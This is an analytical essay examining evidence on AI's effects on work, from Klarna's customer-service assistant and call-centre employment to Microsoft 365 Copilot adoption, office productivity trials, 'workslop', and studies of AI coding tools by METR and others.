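Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known claim about AI in customer support. In a February 2024 press release, which appears in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, Klarna said its assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The assistant handled two thirds of Klarna's support chats and was doing "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents", according to the company. Klarna also said customers were as satisfied as with human staff, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. It expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year, Fortune (2024) reported.

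The figure of 700 people is a surprising conversion from the number of chats. If 700 people had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, each would have handled about 155 per working day, or one every three minutes. They could have done that only if they ran several chats at once or many of the chats were trivial. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tried the assistant, found that it recited help documents and quickly passed him to a human, in effect acting as a filter. Filtering has some value, but it means the software and the staff dealt with different problems, so their times and satisfaction scores are not comparable.

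People soon confused the claim about 700 agents with Klarna's own job cuts. In August 2024 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, talked of shrinking the workforce to about 2,000, and Reuters' *Sweden's Klarna says AI chatbots help shrink headcount* (2024) reported that the company had cut hundreds of jobs as it brought in AI. But Klarna outsourced its customer service, according to Fortune (2024), so most of the people whose chats the assistant took over would not have been Klarna employees.

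Klarna's share prospectus gives figures for both staff and costs, which Banking Dive and Fintech Takes reported.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees at year end | 5,527 | 4,352 | 3,422 |
| Customer service and operations costs | $287 million | $240 million | $203 million |

Staff numbers fell by 21% in both 2023 and 2024, although the assistant did not launch until February 2024. The costs fell by $37 million in 2024, close to the $40 million Klarna had forecast, but they had fallen by $47 million in 2023. AI may have allowed the savings to continue after the easy cuts had been made, but the figures do not show that it caused them. In its prospectus, Klarna credits both AI and a strategic decision to reduce headcount.

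In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). He also promised that customers could always reach a human. His remark about quality is hard to reconcile with the claim, fifteen months earlier, that satisfaction was the same.

Fortune (2025) reported that Klarna's return to hiring began with two freelance support agents, in a pilot that let people work remotely at hours they chose. Klarna hoped such workers would eventually replace the few thousand people it still used through outsourcing firms. It had therefore used human support throughout, and it also kept the AI assistant. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna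 claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

The assistant probably saves Klarna money on simple questions, but the amount is uncertain because the company's figures are before-and-after comparisons or its own conversions. Klarna also had reasons to make AI sound impressive while it prepared to sell shares to the public.

### Call centre jobs

Sam Altman of OpenAI went further than Klarna and predicted that AI would leave customer support jobs "totally gone" (HRD, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, 2026). So far the decline is modest. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put worldwide call centre employment 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, and the latest drop was the steepest. Before that, it had not fallen year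 on year since the company's data began in 2009.

The decline in call-centre employment began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, other white-collar employment kept growing while call-centre employment stalled or shrank, so a general slump in office work is unlikely to explain the decline. Companies may also have moved customers to websites and apps that do not use generative AI, and Revelio's comparison cannot separate the effect of that shift from the effect of chatbots.

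Higher productivity does not lead to a predictable number of job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the American company could have handled the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours. But people who now avoid calling because of long waits might call more if the service improved. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut support costs by 25 to 50%. That is far more than the trials at Alibaba suggest, though those trials used 2024 software.

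The call centre industry has grown in the Philippines, where most of the support agents in the American study worked. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*, citing Fortune, reports that call centre employment there nearly doubled from 2016 to 2025, to 2 million. Piton-Global's *Is AI Actually Replacing Call Centers in the Philippines?* says headcount and revenue both grew in 2025, to about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion. Piton-Global sells outsourcing, so it has an interest in reporting growth, but Fortune's figures also show growth.

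Growth in the Philippines is compatible with a global decline, because companies in rich countries may be sending more of their remaining support work abroad. AI could encourage this. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when software reduces language barriers. The American study offers some evidence for this, since the assistant improved the English of staff in the Philippines more than that of American staff.

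People who leave call centres in middle-income countries often end up in worse jobs. Revelio found that half of those who change jobs move to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% move into technical support, customer success or software and data jobs, where median pay is 7 to 13% higher.

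## AI assistants in office software

Most office workers have no simple measure of output like the number of problems a support agent solves. They write emails, edit documents and sit in meetings, and software companies have sold them AI largely as an addition to the programs they already use. The main example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds an AI assistant to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, the successors of the word processors and spreadsheets of the earlier office boom. When Microsoft announced it in March 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, promised "a new wave of productivity growth".

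### What Copilot does and what it costs

When a user makes a request, Copilot searches the emails, files and meeting transcripts that the user has permission to open. It sends the relevant passages to a language model with the request, and shows the reply inside the program. For a sales manager returning from two weeks' leave, Outlook can summarise a chain of 40 emails and draft an answer. Word can turn last year's proposal and some meeting notes into a first draft of this year's. Teams can summarise a meeting she missed and list who agreed to do what. She still needs to check all three for errors, such as a promise credited to the wrong person.

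Microsoft began selling Copilot to large companies in November 2023 for $30 per user per month, on top of the ordinary Office subscription. Few large customers may pay full price now. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft* that many customers get 20 to 40% off. For small firms, the Business Standard package rose to $14 in July 2026 and costs $23.50 with Copilot, a difference of $9.50, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it*.

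If an hour of an employee's time costs $40, a $30 monthly licence pays for itself by saving 45 minutes a month, provided the employee puts those minutes to use. A finance director can therefore approve it without expecting a large productivity gain.

### How many seats

In January 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported 15 million paid Copilot seats, out of more than 450 million paid Microsoft 365 seats at companies and other organisations. The number of Copilot seats reached 20 million in the following quarter. On its 29 July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported more than 30 million and said "net seat adds" had more than doubled from the previous quarter.

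That last phrase refers to the number of new seats, which rose from about 5 million in one quarter to about 10 million in the next, but some reporters misread it. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft 365 Copilot supera i 30 milioni di licenze a pagamento* says the total more than doubled in a quarter, and MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) says Copilot gained 20 million paid users.

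Microsoft did not give an exact total for Microsoft 365 seats in July. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) estimates 464 million, which means about 6.5% had Copilot, up from 3.3% in January. The company gave no new Copilot total in October.

It's debatable whether 6.5% is a poor result after nearly three years of heavy promotion. Many of the 464 million seats belong to shop, factory and other frontline staff who write few documents, so Copilot could succeed without getting near 100%. The count also leaves out people who use the more limited Copilot Chat, which comes with an ordinary subscription. Microsoft says these users outnumber paid seats several times over. On the other hand, Microsoft 365 for IT Pros points out that the quarter to June is the last of Microsoft's financial year, when big deals tend to close and discounts are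 on offer.

Some of the big customers that Microsoft named in July have a reason to use Copilot whether or not they find it useful. KPMG, EY, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and Wipro all earn money by advising other companies on technology or installing it for them, and they would find it awkward to sell AI projects without using AI themselves.

### Bought, and used

Many of the paid seats may go unused. According to IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption*, Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot, told staff in a leaked memo that only 20 to 30% of paying users used it in a given week. Digital Trends gives the same range but attributes it to surveys of companies, so its origin is unclear. If the figure is right, 4 to 6 million people used Copilot each week when there were 20 million paid seats.

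Microsoft's public statements sound quite different. On the July call, Nadella said average weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams" and conversations per user had nearly doubled in a year. He did not define engagement. If it means how often people use Copilot in the weeks when they use it at all, the memo and the call could both be accurate, since a quarter of licence holders could rely on it while the rest ignored it. He also said customers now reach "high usage" within days instead of months. High usage means that more than 80% of a customer's users are active in a month, and opening the program once may be enough to count as active.

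Microsoft's October figures similarly give the growth in daily users but not their number. The *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, much faster than seats grew between January and July. But a fivefold rise could take daily users from 2% of licence holders to 10%, or from 15% to 75%.

### Paying by use

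A flat monthly fee suits an assistant that answers a few questions a day, but it suits AI agents less well. A single request to an agent can keep a model running for a long time, so a heavy user may cost Microsoft more than the fee brings in. In June 2026 Microsoft began general sales of Copilot Cowork, an agent that can, for example, collect figures from ten reports and build a presentation from them. In July it began charging for Cowork based on usage.

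Customers pay in Copilot Credits, which cost one cent each at the pay-as-you-go rate in Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Guide July 2026* (2026). A long task uses more credits than a short one. A company can set a monthly limit for each person, and someone who reaches it loses access to the metered services until the next month, according to Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing*.

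*Microsoft unveils all-in-one Copilot app, taking on Anthropic and OpenAI* (Bishop, 2026) describes how, in September, Microsoft presented a new Copilot app with Word, Excel and PowerPoint built in and agents that run all the time, and moved more of its AI products to billing by use. Microsoft then scheduled usage billing to be switched on by default for small-business Copilot licences on 1 December. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). That is $40 at the pay-as-you-go rate, so a small firm that keeps the default could pay more for metered use than for the licence. It can also set the limit to zero.

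The new system charges for agents according to how much computing they use. Nadella argues that IT departments will keep paying for basic seats while the departments that benefit from agents will pay for the agents, with spending "tied directly to the value these agents deliver". But an agent that needs four attempts to get a report right costs more than one that gets it right the first time, even though the report is worth the same.

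The number of Copilot customers using credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter to September, though Microsoft did not disclose the starting number. Growth will be harder to interpret from December, because some small firms will be paying for use without having decided to.

### Two experiments from 2023

The first good experiments on AI and office work took place before Copilot went on sale, and used plain chatbots. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) paid 453 university-educated professionals to do two writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email to staff. After the first task, they gave ChatGPT to a random half of the participants. On the second, this group took 40% less time than the other half, and graders from the same professions, who did not know who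 had used AI, scored their work 18% higher. People who had done badly on the first task gained most.

Each task took 20 to 30 minutes and needed no knowledge of a particular company, its customers or a manager's recent instructions. When asked later about their real jobs, many participants who were not using ChatGPT said it lacked that kind of knowledge. Copilot's access to a company's own files is supposed to solve this problem, so the 40% figure can't be applied to Copilot, but Copilot won't necessarily do worse.

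*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One group had no AI, another had GPT-4 (OpenAI's best model at the time), and a third had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. In one set of 18 tasks, the consultants had to think of ideas for a new shoe, choose one, plan how to sell it and write a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of these tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster, and produced answers that graders rated more than 40% higher.

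The other task was a business case. A chief executive wanted to know which of the company's brands to invest in, and the consultants had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with managers. The spreadsheet seemed to give a clear answer, but careful reading of the notes showed that it was misleading. Without AI, 84% of consultants got the right answer. With AI, between 60 and 70% did, and the introduction to prompts did not help. Graders still thought the consultants with AI had argued their recommendations better, even when the recommendations were wrong.

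The researchers built this case so that GPT-4 would fail, so the drop does not show how often AI misleads consultants in ordinary work. Today's models are far stronger and might get it right. The more lasting finding is that experienced people could not tell which tasks suited the model. The errors are also hard to catch for a manager who judges a report partly by how well it reads.

### Sixty-six companies

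The best evidence on Copilot comes from a randomised trial in ordinary workplaces. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 large companies for six months in the first year after Copilot's release. It used records from Microsoft's programs to compare how long workers with and without a Copilot licence spent on email, documents and meetings.

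The clearest change was in email. Workers with a Copilot licence spent about 1.3 fewer hours a week on it than those without one, an average that includes people who hardly used the tool. Those who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. A later version of the paper, covering the second half of the trial, estimates a saving of two hours a week for the 80% of licence holders who used the tool at all. It also finds that they worked less outside normal hours.

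People finished documents somewhat faster. Their time in meetings did not change significantly, and the later version reports no detectable change in the amount of work they did or their mix of tasks.

Dillon and her co-authors attribute this pattern to whether a change needs other people's agreement. A worker can let Copilot summarise a long email without asking anyone, but she needs her colleagues to agree before she can cut the Monday meeting from an hour to half an hour or stop writing a report that nobody needs. The economist Paul David made a similar point about factories that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but changed nothing else. The trial could not test what happens when a company reorganises around the tool, because it gave licences to individuals while many of their colleagues had none.

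The records also don't measure output. They show that someone closed Outlook sooner, but not whether her replies were any good or what she did next. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, but the study is hard to dismiss as marketing because it used random assignment and reported no change in meetings. An average saving of 1.3 hours a week is worth far more than $30 a month if the time goes into useful work.

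### Two British verdicts

The British government tested Copilot with its staff at the end of 2024 and published two evaluations in 2025. The Government Digital Service, which runs shared technology for departments, wrote the *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment: Cross-Government Findings Report*. The Department for Business and Trade wrote *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* about its own staff.

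| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000, in 12 organisations | 1,000 |
| Period | 30 September to 31 December 2024 | October to December 2024 |
| Main evidence | Survey of users | Survey, diaries, interviews, usage records and observed tasks |
| Users' opinion | 82% would not want to go back to working without it | 72% satisfied |
| Headline result | 26 minutes saved per day | No robust evidence of higher productivity |

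The Government Digital Service averaged civil servants' own estimates of how much time Copilot had saved them and got 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a 7.4-hour working day. Nobody timed the same work without Copilot, and few people can say accurately how long they would have taken to write an email that a machine has just drafted for them.

In the department's observed sessions, Copilot users summarised reports and wrote emails faster and better than non-users, although the time saved on emails was extremely small. They made PowerPoint slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately than non-users, although users had reported in the diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. People who took the time-management course in the 1993 study also overrated their gains.

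Usage records offer another check on the 26-minute figure. The department's licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. If people in the larger trial used it about as often, each action would have had to save nearly 23 minutes. That is believable for a summary of an hour-long meeting, but not for a short email. The larger trial may have had heavier users, or its most enthusiastic users may have been more likely to fill in the survey, so the records don't refute the figure, but they do suggest it is too high for the typical licence holder.

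The verdicts differ mostly because the two teams asked different questions. One asked people whether they had saved time. The other also asked whether the time saved had led to more or better work, and could not show that it had. Some of the department's staff said they had moved on to more valuable tasks, while others used the time for training or a lunchtime walk. The teams largely agree on the points they both covered, as most users in both trials liked Copilot and believed it saved them time.

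Press reports overstated the department's evaluation by presenting it as a failure for Copilot. The evaluation says that measuring productivity "was not a key aim" and that it collected little data on the subject. Most participants had volunteered, and the observed sessions were no substitute for a randomised trial.

Microsoft gave a larger British figure on the July 2026 call. It said that NHS England, which runs the country's health service, was giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff after a trial in which the tool saved an average of 43 minutes per person per day. If all of them saved that much, the time would equal the work of about 48,000 full-time employees. A gain of this size ought to show up in something hospitals already measure, such as appointments, waiting times or spending on temporary staff. NHS England could check by giving Copilot to randomly chosen hospitals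 several months before the others and comparing those measures.

The trial of 66 companies and the two British evaluations all tested the Copilot of 2023 and 2024. Microsoft has since changed the models and added Cowork and the always-on agents. It says it has greatly improved the product and that satisfaction scores doubled over three quarters, so the failures in Excel in particular may no longer occur. These are reasons to repeat the trials, but they can't replace new results.

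### Work passed on to colleagues

All of these studies measured the person with the licence, so they would miss any time lost by colleagues. A manager might save half an hour by using AI to turn four bullet points into a three-page memo. If ten colleagues each need five extra minutes to find those points, the organisation loses 20 minutes overall, but a study of the manager would still record a gain.

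In September 2025 researchers at BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab gave the name "workslop" to AI-generated content that looks like good work but lacks the substance to move a task forward. It might be a polished summary that leaves out the decision, or a report whose author has not checked the figures. The recipient has to work out what is missing, then ask for it or do the job again. Their article, *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in Harvard Business Review.

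The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees. About 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, most often from colleagues at their own level. Recipients spent nearly two hours dealing with each incident. The researchers used these answers and the respondents' salaries to estimate a cost of $186 per employee per month. About half of the recipients thought less of the sender's creativity, ability and reliability.

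The $186 a month applies only to employees who receive workslop, about 41% of the workforce, though people often read it as an average for all employees. The researchers calculate that a company with 10,000 employees would lose more than $9 million a year, which matches a count of recipients only. If all 10,000 lost $186 a month, the total would be over $22 million a year. The average across all employees is about $76 a month.

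Even $76 may be too high. The participants chose to take the survey, and people annoyed about AI may have been more likely to answer. They had to judge for themselves whether a colleague had used AI, and could easily mistake a vague, wordy report written by a person for a chatbot's work. They also estimated their own lost time, which is no more reliable than civil servants' estimates of time saved. The survey made no comparison with the years before ChatGPT, when people also sent each other bad work, so it doesn't show how much of the cost is new. BetterUp also benefits commercially if companies believe they need help with how their staff behave at work.

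At $40 an hour, the $76 monthly cost of workslop equals just under two hours of work, while saving 26 minutes a day comes to about nine hours a month. If the estimates are taken at face value, workslop would use up roughly a fifth of the time saved. They rest on people's impressions and come from different countries and tools, so the fraction could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. But the title's claim that workslop is "destroying" productivity is stronger than the survey supports.

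Users also spend time checking AI output before they send it, as *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'* (Hale, 2026) describes. This time partly replaces time lost to workslop, because a sender who skips the checking leaves it to the recipient. A trial could capture both by giving Copilot to whole teams at random and measuring how much each team finishes and how long its members spend correcting each other's work.

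## AI coding tools

Programmers leave a far more detailed record of their work than most office workers do. Software teams log every change to a program with its date, author and often its reviewer, and they know when customers received it. Researchers can therefore trace whether time saved writing code carries through to the finished product, which was not possible in the trials of Copilot in Word and Outlook.

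### Three generations of tools

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, divide AI coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete, which suggests the next few lines while the programmer types, spread from June 2022 with GitHub Copilot (a different product from the Copilot in Microsoft's office programs). Interactive agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, followed in early 2025. They edit several files at once, run tests and correct their own mistakes while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents, on sale since May 2025, work through a whole task on their own and return a finished change. Some products, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can work as either interactive or autonomous agents.

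Suppose an online shop charges too little for delivery to islands. With autocomplete, the programmer finds the right file and starts typing the new rule, and the tool finishes the line. With an interactive agent, she describes the problem in a sentence, and the agent finds the three files that need changing and edits them while she checks each step. With an autonomous agent, she forwards a complaint about the error and reads the proposed fix later.

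### From written code to software in use

The new delivery rule must go through several more steps before it affects a customer. The programmer saves her edits as a commit, a bundle of related changes with a short description. When the code is ready, she opens a pull request, a proposal to add it to the team's shared program. A colleague reviews it, may ask for corrections, and merges it. From time to time the team packages the program as a release, a numbered version for users, who then have to download it or visit the site.

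AI can make writing code much faster without making code review any faster. A study that counts lines of code will therefore tend to find a bigger effect than one that counts releases, even if both follow the same people.

### Slower, and feeling faster

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which programmers with AI finished isolated tasks 21 to 56% faster. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, instead tested AI on the ordinary work of programmers who already knew their software well.

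*IACDM* (2026), a paper on methods for programming with AI, summarises the trial, which ran from February to June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid the use of AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

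The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. At these rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it, and the developer would think it had taken about 48.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from tasks taking 2% longer with AI to 39% longer. The conditions also favoured working without AI, because someone who already knows which line to change gains little from a tool that needs instructions, takes time to answer and may get it wrong. So the trial is poor evidence that AI slowed down programmers in general, even in early 2025.

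The gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured is harder to dismiss. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes part of it to inexperience with AI, and people may learn to judge better. But METR knows of no other study that collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure, so nobody knows how accurate civil servants or office workers are when they estimate how many minutes AI saves them.

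### The trial that people would not join

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Developers | Task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
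| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect, but METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger than these estimates. The trial asked people to do half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused. Those who refused presumably expected the most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so people gave up less money by refusing.

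Among the developers who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they held back tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and eight hours on each of the other two, for a total saving of 24 hours out of 100. If she keeps those two out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of 8 hours out of 80, or 10% instead of 24%.

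Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and could not say how long the task had taken.

The argument that the trial understates the gain assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, but in METR's earlier trial they were wrong about whether it sped them up or slowed them down. The assumption is probably right for the extreme cases, because developers had more practice with AI by late 2025 and a difference between two hours and 20 hours is hard to misjudge. METR concludes that developers were likely faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" on how much faster.

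### What METR has measured since

METR has since tried methods that do not require anyone to give up AI. In one, METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026 and used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time the staff actually spent. The researcher treats this as a soft upper limit on time savings and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

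One reason is that people take on different tasks once they have an agent. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard for her data in half an hour instead of two days, but the time saved overstates the benefit, because the project hardly needs the dashboard and she would never have built it without AI. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers, between February and April 2026, about the value of their work as well as its speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

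Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know about the early-2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported a gain of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

In an example from METR (2026), Claude cuts the time for the tasks people bring to it by 80%, but those tasks have a weight of only about 0.11 in total output, so the overall gain is around 17%. METR suspects even this figure is too high.

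The newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, and were randomly assigned Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one task with an easily measured result, and it can't show how either group would have done without AI. But it suggests that findings from one generation of tools quickly become outdated.

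METR also spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic, where AI helps to build AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace (range 1.1 to 2.9 times). When METR included models from other laboratories, the figure fell to 1.4. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

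### A hundred thousand developers

METR's trials involved a few dozen volunteers, while Demirer and his co-authors followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They combined GitHub's public records with confidential data from Microsoft, its owner, on which developers used which tools. They dated each developer's adoption of Claude Code from the first time the developer saved a change to a settings file that the program reads.

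The developers in this event study chose when to start. The researchers compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI without leaving a public trace.

People may also take up a new tool just as they get busy, which would make any tool look good. To check, the researchers ran the same comparison on two products without AI. GitHub Pro subscribers had no lasting increase in commits, while adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, had an increase of about 23%. Timing could therefore explain some of the 109% increase for interactive agents, but not all of it.

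The table shows the average change between 21 and 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not applicable | 30% |

Press reports quote two seemingly inconsistent sets of figures from this study. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* gives 180% more coding activity (measured by commits), 50% more projects and 30% more releases, which are the rounded sums for all the tools together. Other accounts say that developers wrote 741% more code and released 20% more software, which are the figures for interactive agents alone. There is no release figure for autonomous agents because they cannot publish releases themselves.

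The 180% figure adds up gains from different groups of developers. The autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022, and the agent figures come from a different, less active group in 2025. Each percentage is also an average across people, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. The least active quarter of developers raised their commits by 217% with interactive agents, and the most active quarter by 62%. For the most active quarter, who write most of the code, the gains from all three generations of tools add up to about 90%, half the headline figure.

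Developers who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases, while those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or Codex showed no clear change. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the difference is because Claude Code was better or because it attracted more capable programmers.

A release is of little use until somebody installs it, so the researchers also looked at app stores. New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the agents arrived to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. On Google Play, a long decline stopped and partly reversed.

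Total use of the new apps, measured by the ratings or downloads that each month's releases collected in their first three months, was flat or falling. On the iPhone, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be bad, or there may be too many for people to find. The data also leave out the software that companies write for themselves, which can be well worth having even if only twelve people use it.

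### Why more code adds so little

Demirer and his co-authors explain the shrinking gain with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is zero, the inputs are like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless without extra wheels. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI-assisted output and human work, which is close to zero.

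A simple version of their formula, with equal weights chosen only for illustration, is:

Y = (0.5x^-3 + 0.5h^-3)^(-1/3)

Here Y is finished output, x is AI-assisted coding, and h is the human work of reviewing, testing and deciding. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. Before AI, x, h and Y are all 1. If AI raises coding to 2.8, matching the 180% increase in commits, and human work stays at 1, x^-3 is about 0.046 and the bracket comes to 0.523. Y is then 1.24, a 24% increase in output. If coding became unlimited, the x term would vanish and Y would reach only 1.26.

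So nearly all of the possible gain has already arrived at 2.8, and further improvements in coding add almost nothing. The researchers' own version gives a weight of 0.75 to the work coming up from the stage below and 0.25 to human effort, and applies the formula again at every stage. Starting from commits, it works out like this:

| Stage | Commits rise 2.8-fold | Commits become unlimited |
|---|---|---|
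| Pull requests | +52% | +59% |
| Projects | +29% | +32% |
| Releases | +19% | +20% |

Releases rose by 30%, somewhat more than the formula allows. That fits the researchers' view that agents also help directly with later stages, by summarising changes or opening pull requests.

They call the exercise suggestive, and it is weak evidence on its own. They fitted both numbers to the results for autocomplete, the oldest of the tools, and assumed that the same numbers hold at every stage. They also held human effort fixed, which they describe as a significant simplification. In practice, a programmer who spends less time typing can spend more time reviewing.

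With that change, the equal-weight formula gives a 52% rise in output instead of 24% when AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast. This assumes that the programmer starts with half her day on coding and half on everything else, then divides her time as well as possible. If coding took no time at all, her output would be about 2.5 times as high, because she would have the whole day for the rest of her work.

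Kwa uses a formula of this kind, in which researchers can move time between tasks, to argue for much larger gains. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the new code is as good as the old, Kwa calculates that each now gets about 2.8 times as much done. The result hardly changes for any elasticity between 0.5 and 2. He rejects much lower values because an elasticity of 0.3 would mean that researchers code 114 times as fast as before and spend only 3.5% of their time on it. After allowing for some differences in the code, he lowers his estimate to roughly 2.5 times, and adds that others at METR disagree.

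Lines of code are an unreliable basis for this. Kwa himself notes that developers in METR's early-2025 trial added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. He also concedes that people write a lot of barely useful code now that it takes little effort, and that they enjoy doing it.

Interactive agents raised lines of code on GitHub by 741%, or 8.4-fold, slightly more than at Anthropic. Kwa's simplest calculation implies that output nearly tripled, but releases rose by 20%. The extra code on GitHub may have been worth far less, or each release may now contain more. The number of releases doesn't measure value either, because it includes new features and corrected spelling mistakes equally.

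### An order to double output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company was close to an ideal place for AI to succeed, since it paid for Cursor and Claude Code without limits on seats or tokens.

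The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Compared with colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same month, developers who started using AI increased their output by about 12% at first, and the gain grew with use to about 1.5 times by April 2026. The rest of the growth occurred among all developers at the same time, so it might have come from AI, for instance through better models or automatic reviewers, or from something else. AI's total effect therefore lies somewhere between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

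The order itself seems to have had little direct effect. In a simple model, output rose by roughly 10% after the announcement, but that small effect disappeared and even turned slightly negative after adjusting for how much AI each person had used. But many developers took up Claude Code in the months after the order. The order may have mattered a good deal by getting them started, though a study of one company cannot separate that effect from whatever else was happening at the time.

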